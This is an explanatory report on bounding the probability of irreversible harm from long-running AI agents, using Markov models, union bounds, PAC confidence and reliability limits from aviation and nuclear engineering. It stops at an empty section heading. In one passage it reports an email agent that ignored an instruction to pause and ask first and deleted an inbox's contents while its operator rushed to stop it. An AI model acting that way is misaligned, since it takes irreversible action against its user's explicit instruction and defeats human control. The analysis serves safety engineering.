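# Probabilistic safety guarantees for long-running autonomous agents

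## What a safety guarantee for a long-running agent says

A probabilistic safety guarantee is an upper limit on the chance that an autonomous agent does serious harm over a stated period of operation, together with the argument for that limit. Such an agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, decides what to do, and acts, without waiting for a person. Examples include a heating controller and a language model with access to a company's email. An agent that runs for months repeats this cycle thousands of times, so a negligible chance of disaster each time can become a large chance over the whole period.

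Controllers have run like this for decades, but language models have only recently begun to. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes agents that make progress over hours, days or weeks, recover from failures and resume where they left off, whereas older chat-window agents stopped at the end of a single sitting. Between August 7 and August 17, 2026, dozens of copies of Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in about 13 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote none of the mathematics. Lean rejects faulty steps, so mistakes in that proof did little more than waste time, but most jobs that people give to agents have no such checker.

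### The loop and its vocabulary

A *cycle* is one round of observing, deciding and acting. *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) presents the repeated cycle as a short algorithm that is still useful. The algorithm reads the current state, chooses a control by a given rule, draws the next state at random with probabilities that depend on the state and the control, advances the clock by one, and repeats.

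The *state* is everything about the agent and its surroundings that affects what happens next. For a heated building, it is the temperature of each room and which heater is on. For a language-model agent, it is much larger and includes the files, the permissions, the text the model can currently read, and the notes it left for itself. An agent can easily lose some of this. Anthropic reports that early attempts at the Fermat proof failed because the agents lost track of where the project stood, and that the effort succeeded after switching to a platform that kept a shared graph of theorem statements outside the models.

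The *unsafe set* is the collection of states that the agent must never enter, usually because nobody can undo the harm. Goldman (2026) reports a case that came close to this set and may have reached it. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had run an agent in a test inbox for weeks. When the agent was given the real inbox, it ignored an instruction to pause and ask first, and deleted the contents while Yue ran to the computer to stop it. Whether the emptied inbox is in the unsafe set depends on whether the messages can be recovered, for example from a trash folder. If no copy exists, the emptied inbox is an *absorbing state*, one that the system never leaves. Analysts often treat every unsafe state as absorbing, even if the agent would carry on working afterwards, because they want to know whether the harm ever happened.

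The *horizon* is the number of cycles that a guarantee covers, which may be infinite. The *per-cycle failure probability*, or *hazard rate*, is the chance that the agent enters the unsafe set in the next cycle, given that it has stayed out so far.

These numbers are meaningless until someone chooses what counts as a cycle. Holloran (2026), in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, describes a small computer that starts a coding agent on eight software projects five times a day. The agent sorts bug reports, repairs failing tests and proposes changes, which Holloran reviews before merging. If each session is one cycle, five months contain about 750 cycles. Counting each command as a cycle would give far more cycles, each with a much smaller chance of failure, but the total risk would be the same.

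As a running example, suppose an agent manages a firm's records and runs one cycle an hour, or 8,760 cycles a year. Its owner accepts at most a 1% chance of irreversible harm in a year. The unsafe set contains every state in which records are gone and no backup exists. Spread evenly over the year, the 1% limit allows a little more than a one-in-a-million chance of irreversible harm each hour.

### Markov chains and decision processes

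To calculate anything about a long-running agent, we need a model of how it moves between states. The simplest useful model is a *Markov chain*, in which the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state.

The hourly agent can be in one of three states. In "normal", the backup works. In "exposed", the backup has failed but the records are intact. In "lost", the records are gone. From normal, the agent has a 98% chance of staying there in each cycle and a 2% chance of moving to exposed. From exposed, it has a 90% chance of returning to normal, a 9.9% chance of staying exposed, and a 0.1% chance of moving to lost. Lost is absorbing, which means the agent never leaves it. These figures are invented, but they show that the hazard depends on the state, which a single failure rate would hide. The hazard is zero in normal and 1 in 1,000 in exposed. Since the agent spends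 about one hour in 46 exposed, its average hazard is roughly 2 in 100,000 per cycle, nearly twenty times the owner's limit.

The Markov condition fails if a backup that failed three days ago is harder to repair than one that failed an hour ago, because the state "exposed" then covers situations with different futures. The modeller has to split it into separate states. Including more of the past in the state can always restore the condition, but this increases the number of states, which quickly becomes unmanageable for a language model with a long memory.

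A *Markov decision process* adds a choice of action in each state. In the exposed state, the agent might continue its ordinary work, with the 0.1% risk, or stop to fix the backup, with a risk of, say, 0.01%. A rule for choosing actions is a *policy*. Under a policy that depends only on the current state and never changes, the decision process becomes a Markov chain again. The analyst can also leave the policy open and compute the chance of harm under the worst possible choices. The result is an upper limit for any agent that picks from the listed actions, even if nobody knows its policy.

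Engineers used these models long before anyone applied them to language-model agents, and the methods for bounding the chance of harm come from three older fields. Reliability engineering contributed failure rates and the practice of limiting them. Its safety integrity levels, which underlie many technical standards, specify acceptable probabilities or rates of failure for safety-critical equipment. Stochastic control contributed ways to choose actions under random disturbances. Abate and colleagues used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last cycle to the first, to find the policy most likely to stay safe. Computer science contributed probabilistic model checking, in which an algorithm computes the probability that a Markov model satisfies a precisely stated property. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, date its beginnings to the 1980s,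 when the main concern was the correctness of randomised algorithms. Engineers later applied it to airbags, pacemakers and spacecraft, and one analysis of the Bluetooth protocol handled models with more than ten billion states. The fields now overlap. Abate, Katoen and colleagues, for instance, approximate a continuous system by a finite Markov chain and then model-check the chain.

### Three different questions

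People use "safe" to mean different things. Three of those meanings matter here, and a guarantee that is good for one can be useless for another.

One kind of guarantee gives the probability that an agent stays safe for N cycles. In an example from Abate and colleagues, a house has several rooms, only one heater may run at a time, and every room must stay within a comfortable temperature range until morning. Random draughts mean that whether the rooms will do so is a matter of probability rather than a yes or no. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) defines this probability as the chance that the state lies in the safe set at every step up to the horizon, starting from the worst permitted state. The *reachability probability* of the unsafe set is the chance of entering it within the horizon, which equals one minus the chance of staying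 safe. The owner of the hourly agent has set a limit of this kind.

The *reach-avoid probability* is the chance that an agent reaches a target set without first entering the unsafe set. For a taxi, this could be the chance of bringing a passenger to the airport without a crash. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) rightly treats reach-avoid as a separate problem from staying safe, since a taxi that never leaves the rank is safe but never delivers its passenger. If the reach-avoid probability within two hours is 95%, the remaining 5% includes both crashes and trips delayed by traffic, and only the crashes are harm. The probability also doesn't cover anything that happens after the passenger gets out.

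A boat in a harbour is safe forever only if no wave can rise above the harbour wall. Laurenti and Lahijanian put this in general terms. The chance of staying safe forever is the chance of safely reaching a region within the safe set that the system never leaves. If there is no such region, the chance is zero. This is the case for the heated house, because Abate and colleagues model its disturbances with a bell curve, which has no largest value. The rooms will eventually leave the comfortable range however good the controller is. An agent with a fixed hazard above zero will also eventually fail, even if the hazard is one in a billion. A safety guarantee therefore often has to be limited to a finite horizon.

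### The full statement, and its two probabilities

With the terms in place, a complete guarantee for the hourly agent's kind of question has this form:

> Under assumptions A, with confidence at least 1 − δ over the data, the chance that the agent enters the unsafe set within N cycles is at most ε.

In symbols, where the outer probability is over the data and the inner one over the agent's future run:

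> P_data [ P_run (enter the unsafe set within N cycles) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

The owner has already fixed two of the letters: N is 8,760 and ε is 0.01. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, pose their problem in the same form with an infinite horizon. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct": "probably" corresponds to δ and "approximately" to ε.)

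ε limits the probability that the agent causes irreversible harm, while δ limits the probability that the testing procedure produces a false bound. If the guarantee is true and a thousand copies of the hourly agent each run for a year, one should expect ten or fewer to cause irreversible harm. δ is needed because testers see only a finite sample of the agent's behaviour, and a lucky sample can make a dangerous agent look safe. If a thousand teams each gathered fresh data and ran the same calculation with δ = 0.001, one should expect about one team at most to announce a false bound. Once a particular team has its data, its bound is either true or false, so the 99.9% describes how reliable the procedure is over repeated tests.

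Running the agent for a second year uses up more of the risk that ε limits but doesn't change δ, provided the bound rests on the same data. If the bound is false, it is false for every copy of the agent, even though the copies may fail independently of one another. Before collecting data, one can promise only that the overall chance of harm is at most about ε + δ, because an agent with a false bound might be certain to fail. With ε at 1% and δ at the 5% customary in much of science, that limit is about 6%, mostly because of δ, rather than the 1% the owner asked for.

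Luckily a small δ is cheap. In the method of Wu and colleagues the number of random samples required is at least

> (2/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + m)

where m is the number of adjustable coefficients in the function that serves as the proof. With m = 10, ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.001, that is 1,128 samples. Making δ a thousand times smaller raises the figure to 1,588. Making ε a thousand times smaller raises it to about 1.1 million. Confidence enters through a logarithm, whereas each reduction in the failure probability has to be paid for in full.

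The same paper uses ε for two different quantities, which can mislead a reader comparing guarantees. In its problem statement, ε bounds the chance of ever leaving the safe set. In its theorems, and in the sample formula above, ε is the failure allowance for a single step, and the chance of staying safe for the whole run is at least (1 − ε)^K, where K is the largest number of steps the system may need to reach a region it never leaves. With ε = 0.03 and K = 15, that bound is 0.63, so the risk over the whole run could be as high as 0.37, about twelve times ε. In this report, ε always refers to the full horizon.

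The remaining part of the guarantee is A, the assumptions, which have no probability attached. Wu and colleagues assume that they know exactly how the system responds to a disturbance, and that disturbances are independent draws from one unchanging distribution and stay within a known range. These assumptions are reasonable for a small mathematical model, but for an agent working in the real world, somebody has to justify them. If one fails, neither ε nor δ measures the damage. Yue's weeks of trouble-free running were on a test inbox, so any bound computed from them, at whatever confidence, would have applied to the real inbox only on the assumption that it was similar to the test one.

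## Turning a lifetime risk limit into a per-cycle limit

The owner of the hourly agent accepts a 1% chance of irreversible harm in a year. The agent takes its risks one cycle at a time, so engineers need to convert this yearly limit into a limit for each cycle. The per-cycle limit depends on how small risks accumulate over 8,760 cycles.

### How the risk adds up

To get through the year, the agent has to survive the first cycle, then the second given that it survived the first, and so on. Let p_t be the hazard in cycle t. The chance of surviving all N cycles is a product:

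> P(safe for N cycles) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_N)

This is exact even if the cycles influence one another, because each hazard is already conditional on the agent having been safe so far. If the hazard is the same number p in every cycle, the product becomes (1 − p)^N, and

> P(harm within N cycles) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the hourly agent has a hazard of 0.0001, so it has a 99.99% chance of getting through any given hour without causing harm. Its chance of getting through all 8,760 hours of a year is 0.9999^8,760, or about 42%, which leaves about a 58% chance of harm within the year. Telling an owner who asks about the year that the agent is "99.99% safe" is therefore misleading, because that figure is only correct for a single hour.

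A simpler formula is nearly as good when the risks are small. The agent can enter the unsafe set for the first time in only one cycle. For that to be cycle t, it must survive all the earlier cycles and then fail, and the chance of this is at most p_t. Adding up these chances gives the *union bound*:

> P(harm within N cycles) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N

If no hazard exceeds p, the right-hand side is at most Np. The argument nowhere assumes that the cycles are independent.

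Independence does matter if we know only an average failure rate. In the first of two cases, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone installed the agent with the wrong permissions, which makes it destroy something every hour, and otherwise it is harmless. The chance of damage is then 1 in 10,000 for a randomly chosen hour and also for the whole year. In the second case, the agent causes damage in exactly one of its first 10,000 hours, chosen at random. The average rate is the same, but the chance of damage within the first year is 87.6%. Putting the average rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N gives 58%, which is wrong in both cases. The union bound gives 87.6%, which is a valid upper limit in the first case and exactly right in the second.

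For a constant hazard, the two formulas compare as follows over 8,760 hourly cycles:

| Hazard per hour | Chance of harm in a year | Union bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.98% | above 100%, so useless |
| 0.0001 | 58.4% | 87.6% |
| 0.00001 | 8.4% | 8.8% |
| 0.000001 | 0.872% | 0.876% |

We can work backwards from the owner's limit to the highest hazard allowed per cycle. The exact formula gives 1 − 0.99^(1/8760), or about 1.15 × 10⁻⁶. The union bound gives 0.01/8760, or about 1.14 × 10⁻⁶. The union bound's limit is only half a percent stricter, and it still works if the hazard varies between cycles but stays below that limit. For small lifetime limits, we may as well divide by the number of cycles. The agent with a hazard of 0.0001 is at about 87 times the per-cycle limit.

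The hazards don't have to be equal, as long as their sum stays within the limit. The owner could allow more risk in the hour when the agent reorganises its archive and less in the others.

Now suppose the firm runs 1,000 of these agents and wants at most a 1% chance that any of them causes irreversible harm in a year. Together they run 8.76 million cycles, so the limit falls to about 1.14 × 10⁻⁹ per cycle. If each agent instead had its own 1% chance of causing harm, and they failed independently, the chance of at least one failure would be 99.996%. But copies of the same model may well fail together, since one strange input could make them all fail. In the extreme case, where either all of them fail or none do, the chance of any harm is 1%, but all 1,000 agents would cause it at once. The expected number of failures is ten a year in both cases.

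### When failure becomes certain

Under a fixed hazard, failure is certain in the long run. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states a more general result for hazards that change from cycle to cycle and depend on everything that has happened before. The paper applies it to language-model agents that may overlook a safety instruction from many turns earlier, such as a request to ask before deleting email.

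Suppose that for each cycle t, the hazard is at least q_t after every possible history of safe operation. If the sum q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + … grows without limit, the agent enters the unsafe set with probability 1.

The proof takes four steps.

1. To be safe after n cycles, the agent must be safe after n − 1 and then survive one more. Whatever happened earlier, it survives that cycle with a probability of at most 1 − q_n. So P(safe for n cycles) ≤ (1 − q_n) × P(safe for n − 1 cycles).
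2. Applying this again and again, back to a safe start, gives P(safe for n cycles) ≤ (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − q_n).
3. For any number x, 1 − x is at most e^(−x). The product is therefore at most e^(−(q₁ + q₂ + … + q_n)).
4. As n grows, the sum in the exponent grows without limit and the whole expression shrinks to zero. An agent that is safe forever is also safe for n cycles, for every n, so the chance of staying safe forever is zero.

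The cycles need not be independent, because the floor q_t holds whatever happened in earlier cycles. Even an agent that learns from its near misses will eventually fail with probability 1 if its hazard never falls below some fixed value above zero.

The theorem assumes a hazard floor, and the hard part is showing that a real agent has one. A model that picks its words at random could in principle produce almost any command, so a hazard of exactly zero is implausible unless something outside the model blocks the command. But a hazard above zero isn't enough, as Shen and colleagues point out, because the floors have to add up to infinity.

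With a hazard of 0.01/t, the sum grows without limit, so eventual failure is certain, but the hourly agent would have only about a 9% chance of failing in its first year. Its cumulative chance of failure would take nearly 10³⁰ hours, far longer than the age of the universe, to reach one half. The finite version of the result is more useful in practice. If the hazard is at least q in each of n cycles, the chance of harm is at least 1 − (1 − q)^n. With q = 0.001, this lower bound passes one half after 693 cycles.

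In Shen and colleagues' version, n counts safety-critical opportunities, the occasions when the agent could break a rule that still applies. A hundred turns of small talk between two deletions don't increase n. Because q is a lower bound on the hazard, the result can only show that an agent is dangerous; a safety guarantee needs an upper bound.

### Allowances that shrink

The union bound also works over an infinite horizon, provided the ceilings add up to a finite number. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6, the owner could set the ceiling for cycle t at

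> p_t = 0.01 × 6/(π²t²)

These ceilings add up to 0.01, so an agent that kept to them would have at most a 1% chance of ever causing irreversible harm, however long it ran.

The schedule is loose at first but soon becomes extremely strict. The first cycle may carry a risk of 0.6%, and the first day uses about 97.5% of the lifetime allowance. From the fourth day onwards, the limit is lower than the flat per-cycle limit of 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ that would be enough for a single year. By cycle 8,760 it is about 8 × 10⁻¹¹, leaving a total of 7 × 10⁻⁷ for all the years after the first.

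The owner can choose a gentler schedule. Allotting half the allowance to the first year, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on also keeps the total at 1%. If the owner spreads each year's share evenly, the hourly ceiling is about 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ in the first year and 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ in the tenth. Under any such schedule, the ceiling has to approach zero. Lowering the ceiling doesn't lower the agent's hazard, so to stay within the limit, the hazard itself has to keep falling or the agent has to reach a set of states in which it is zero.

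Shen and colleagues show that an agent whose hazard is always above zero is not certain to fail eventually. In their example, the hazard starts at 1/2 and halves at each opportunity to fail, to 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. Half of such agents fail at the first opportunity, but about 29% stay safe forever.

### Choosing the limit and its unit

The right unit for a risk limit depends on how the harm comes about. A reactor protection system matters only when the reactor needs to shut down, so its limit is set per demand. Flight-control software runs throughout the flight, so its limit is set per hour. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives the requirements as 10⁻³ failures per demand for the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft control.

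A language-model agent resembles both, because it may run around the clock but most of what it does is harmless. Suppose the records agent permanently deletes something 200 times a year and can do irreversible harm in no other way. The owner's 1% limit then allows a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per deletion. This is equivalent to 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, but easier to work with for a tester who can stage deletions. The two limits are no longer equivalent if the agent gets busier. At 2,000 deletions a year, the same per-deletion risk produces a 9.5% chance of harm, so a limit per action needs a cap on the number of actions. A limit per task has a similar weakness, because a three-day task contains many more chances to fail than a ten-minute one.

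I would therefore set the limit over a year or a lifetime, which is the period that matters to whoever suffers the harm, and then divide it into smaller limits for whatever unit the engineers can test. The period has to be explicit, because an agent that meets a 1% limit every year can have a 4.9% chance of causing harm over five years.

People have to choose the 1% limit, because no formula supplies it. Littlewood treats it as a judgement about what risk society will accept, which regulators make on its behalf after weighing benefits and costs. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes technical standards, likewise starts from a "tolerable risk". In an example from IEC (2022), a hazard would kill one person about every ten years without a safeguard. A safeguard that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 reduces this to about one death every 800 years. People must first decide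 whether that is rare enough, and their decision determines how good the safeguard has to be.

### Limits in older industries

The aviation figure has a rough origin, described in an appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration. In the 1960s, British regulators certifying Concorde put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all catastrophic system failures together. Analysing every hazard against a collective limit was impractical, so the regulators assumed there were no more than 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. This is the union bound again, with the risk divided among kinds of failure instead of cycles.

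The FAA still uses a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic failures, which would normally destroy the aircraft. The limit rises to 10⁻⁷ for failures that could kill or seriously injure a few people, and to 10⁻⁵ for those that cause distress and perhaps injuries. A catastrophic failure should be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen in the whole working life of all aircraft of a type. If a type flies 50 million hours in total, a failure with a rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a 5% chance of ever occurring.

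The FAA requires more than meeting the number. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ does not excuse a failure that experience shows can happen, and as a rule no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however unlikely it is. The owner of the records agent could apply the single-failure rule by making sure that no single command can erase both the records and their backup.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with separate failure limits for continuous and on-demand use. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) lists the upper limits. The third column below converts the hourly limits into the chance of failure over a year of continuous running.

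| Level | Limit per hour | Chance in a year at that limit | Limit per demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 8.4% | 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.87% | 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.088% | 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0088% | 10⁻⁴ |

The single records agent would need a hazard rate of about 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, at the strict end of SIL 1. The fleet of 1,000 would need one near the strict end of SIL 4, which runs from 10⁻⁸ down to 10⁻⁹ in the tables Engineers Ireland publishes. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) accepts no claim below 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour for a system in continuous use, and the fleet's target is only just above that limit.

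The comparison is loose, because these levels apply to a *safety function*, such as opening a valve when the pressure gets too high. As Ladkin notes, IEC 61508 has no such numerical limits for software on its own. It classes software faults as systematic, meaning that the same input always triggers the same fault, and uses probabilities only for random hardware failures. Littlewood considers this distinction very misleading. Nobody knows when the input that triggers a bug will next turn up, so the time of the next failure is uncertain even if the bug is perfectly repeatable. I think Littlewood is right, and the argument is even stronger for a language model that can respond differently to the same input.

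Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation also limits the reliability that a manufacturer may claim. Its *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) gives 10⁻⁴ per demand as the lowest failure probability that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system. Without a robust justification, the claimed probability should be no lower than about 3 × 10⁻¹, or nearly one failure in three demands. The records agent's target of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per deletion is below the 10⁻⁴ limit, so by this standard it is too ambitious for one computer system to meet alone.

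Combining several weak safeguards doesn't necessarily help. If three safeguards each fail 30% of the time and fail independently, all three fail together only 2.7% of the time. ONR warns inspectors against multiplying failure rates this way, because the same software fault may defeat every safeguard, and suggests claiming a failure probability no lower than about 10⁻¹ for a group of low-integrity systems. The union bound, which adds risks, holds under any dependence, but multiplying failure rates can understate the risk when safeguards tend to fail together.

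The nuclear figure also shows that a failure rate can be badly misleading without its unit. A protection system that fails once in 10,000 demands, and faces one demand a year, has a 0.01% chance of failing in that year. An agent with the same failure probability in every hourly cycle, like the one at the start of this section, has a 58% chance of harm over a year.

### Limits for AI by late 2026

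Hardly anything comparable existed for AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found that the thresholds in developers' safety frameworks were largely qualitative or based on capabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise concludes that developers mostly use a model's capabilities as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm.

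None of the following developer thresholds is stated as a probability per hour, per task or per year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) covers cyber-attack thresholds at three leading developers. Google DeepMind's applies when a model gives enough help with attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", with no figure for either the harm or its probability. OpenAI's "High" threshold applies when a model removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anthropic had no cyber threshold in the February 2026 version of its policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another developer's framework, which depends on whether a model "would uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. These thresholds are also mainly about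 people misusing a model, whereas the owner of the records agent is worried about the agent's own mistakes.

Anterola and colleagues propose common numerical minimums. For misuse, they multiply attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm a success causes, then compare the result with and without AI. Their cyber figures are illustrative, and they found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons. An expected-harm limit also differs from the owner's limit. It treats a 1% chance of losing $1 billion the same as a certain loss of $10 million, which makes it a poor fit for irreversible harm.

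Legislators have been more precise about severity than about probability. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This partly defines the guarantee's unsafe set but gives neither ε nor N. The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act asks developers to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but, as Jackson and colleagues observe, doesn't define the term. They also say that one reason the older industries' numbers are hard to copy is that nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually list the ways their systems fail, while nobody can yet do that for a general-purpose model in an open-ended environment.

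The EU code requires developers to fix measurable risk tiers in advance, so that they can't relax the tiers shortly before a release. But according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, each developer decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. Because the tiers are based on model capabilities, a developer can apparently comply without stating a probability of harm.

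## Estimating the failure rate from testing and operation

The owner of the hourly agent has a limit of about 1.15 × 10⁻⁶ per cycle and now needs evidence that the agent stays within it. The simplest evidence is a long record without failures.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent has run n cycles without entering the unsafe set, and every cycle independently carried the same hazard p. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. A large p would make the record surprising, so we can get an upper bound by finding the hazard that leaves only a 5% chance of it:

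> (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20. The bound has 95% confidence, because any higher hazard would produce a failure-free record less than 5% of the time. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and at 99.9% it becomes 6.9.

To show with 95% confidence that the hourly agent meets its limit, testers need about 2.6 million failure-free cycles, or 298 years of hourly operation. For 99% confidence, they need 458 years. One year without failures shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is at most 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. An agent with that failure rate would have a 95% chance of causing harm in the following year.

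Defining a shorter cycle doesn't reduce the testing time required, because the limit on the probability of failure per cycle falls in proportion. Showing with 95% confidence that the agent meets a small yearly limit ε always takes about 3/ε years of operation without a failure.

If the agent fails k times in n cycles, the same reasoning gives the *Clopper–Pearson bound*. This is the hazard p at which k or fewer failures would have only a 5% chance:

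> Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n−i) = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick which i of the n cycles fail. When k = 0, the sum has a single term, (1 − p)^n, and the formula reduces to the one above. The table shows how failures lengthen the test.

| Failures seen | Upper bound on the hazard | Years of hourly operation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 298 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 472 |
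| 2 | 6.3/n | 626 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,046 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 1,688 |

Testers have to choose n in advance and count every failure. If engineers repair the agent after a failure, or the supplier updates the model, testing has to start over because the earlier results came from a different agent.

### What copies and simulators save

Running copies of the agent in parallel shortens the calendar time needed without reducing the total agent-years. The owner can collect 298 agent-years by running 298 agents for a year or 1,000 agents for 109 days.

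Running 299 agents for a full year is the better plan. The 1,000 agents all stop before day 110, so they can't reveal a fault that appears only after six months of accumulated notes, and their results apply to a whole year only if the hazard stays constant during a run. The year-long runs don't need this assumption. Each is a single trial, and 299 trials without harm show with 95% confidence that the chance of harm in a year is at most 1%, even if the hazard changes during the year. The runs still have to be independent, and 299 copies that process the same inbox on the same day may provide little more evidence than one trial.

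A simulator saves time if the agent spends most of each hour-long cycle waiting. If one simulated cycle takes a minute of computing, 2.6 million cycles take five years on one machine or 18 days on 100. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes a similar calculation for software with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. If each test takes a tenth of a second, waiting for one failure takes 1.14 million years for software that handles ten inputs a second, but only 32 years for software that handles one an hour. Butler and Finelli warned that slow systems usually do more work per input, so each test takes longer, and that testers also have to check every answer. Simulation doesn't speed up an agent that computes for the whole hour, although it does allow testers to run more copies at once.

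### The case against testing for very low rates

Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded that testing cannot demonstrate the low failure rates required of life-critical software. Their example system fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours. Even with 10,000 units running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years for a single failure, and they can rarely afford more than ten units of such expensive systems.

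Reaching a very low failure rate by repairing faults as they are found can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli showed this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Extrapolating this trend, they estimated that reaching the required level, 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, would take 23 repairs. The 23rd fault would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

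Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian route. They calculated the probability that software survives a further time t, given that it has already run for a time t₀ without failing. This calculation needs a *prior*, a statement of what the assessor believed about the failure rate before the test. With a prior meant to express complete ignorance, the result is

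> P(no failure in the next t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After one year without failure, the hourly agent has an even chance of getting through another. It needs 99 years without failure for a 99% chance. This is less than 298 years because the formula averages over the possible failure rates, whereas the earlier bound has to hold with 95% confidence. An assessor with no other knowledge who wants an even chance of 10⁹ hours without failure must first see 10⁹ hours without failure.

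Strong prior beliefs would shorten the test, but someone has to justify them. Littlewood and Strigini show that a good track record provides only limited support for such beliefs. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, an assessor who started with no knowledge of the method should put the next project's chance of success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is about 92% after ten projects.

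In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the basic argument after twenty years and stood by it. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but confidence in the results then depended on the simulator and the program that judges each result. Requirements had also become stricter. A proposed British reactor needed a protection system that fails at most once in 10⁹ demands, a hundred times stricter than the equivalent requirement two decades earlier. They also corrected the common misreading that they had proposed a fixed limit on how low a failure probability anyone can demonstrate, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. They had not, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

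The hourly agent shows why they were right not to name one. Its target is about a thousand times looser than the aviation figure, and a firm that can run 299 independent copies for a year can test it. The fleet of 1,000 agents has a per-cycle limit a thousand times lower. Testing alone would require 298,000 agent-years without a failure, which is not feasible, so the fleet would need some other kind of evidence.

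### Evidence that there is no fault

A system without any relevant fault can't fail, however long it runs. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, set out what follows from this, and Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, turned it into a usable method. Let P₀ be the probability that the system has no fault that could lead to the unsafe set. Then

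> P(safe for N cycles) = P₀ + (1 − P₀) × P(safe for N cycles, given a fault) ≥ P₀

The lower bound P₀ doesn't depend on N. Strigini and Povyakalo describe a system that must handle 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90% sure of no accident, its makers could show that it fails at most once in 100,000 demands. A 90% probability that it has no fault gives at least the same assurance, and would still give it over ten million demands.

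The advantage grows with the number of copies. Bertolino and Strigini consider a critical system in a car model that sells a million units, which together make 3 billion trips in ten years. Even if the probability of failure is only 10⁻⁹ per trip, the chance that no car ever fails is only 5%. If there is instead a 90% probability that the system has no fault, that chance is at least 90%.

The argument suits a guard placed around a language model better than the model itself, because the model might produce almost any command. Bertolino and Strigini think such a claim plausible for a very simple, thoroughly checked program, or for a specific kind of failure that a formal proof rules out. Suppose the records agent can delete files only through a short program that first checks the backup, and there is no other way to lose the records. If the probability that this program has no relevant fault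 is 99.5%, the chance of irreversible harm is at most 0.5%, however long the agent runs. The same limit applies to the whole fleet because all the agents use the same program.

However, if the program does have a fault, every copy has it, and P₀ does not measure how often it causes harm. Strigini and Povyakalo describe airliner software with a 90% probability of having no catastrophic fault, which would be unacceptable if, in the remaining 10% of cases, it failed on one flight in a hundred. Testing is good at excluding faults that cause such frequent failures. Bertolino and Strigini point to the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance system had a defect that was certain to cause the loss of the mission. A single realistic test can expose such a defect.

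Someone also has to justify P₀, for instance from the record of similar programs put through the same checks. In their 2011 reassessment, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, which they considered the most useful figure.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

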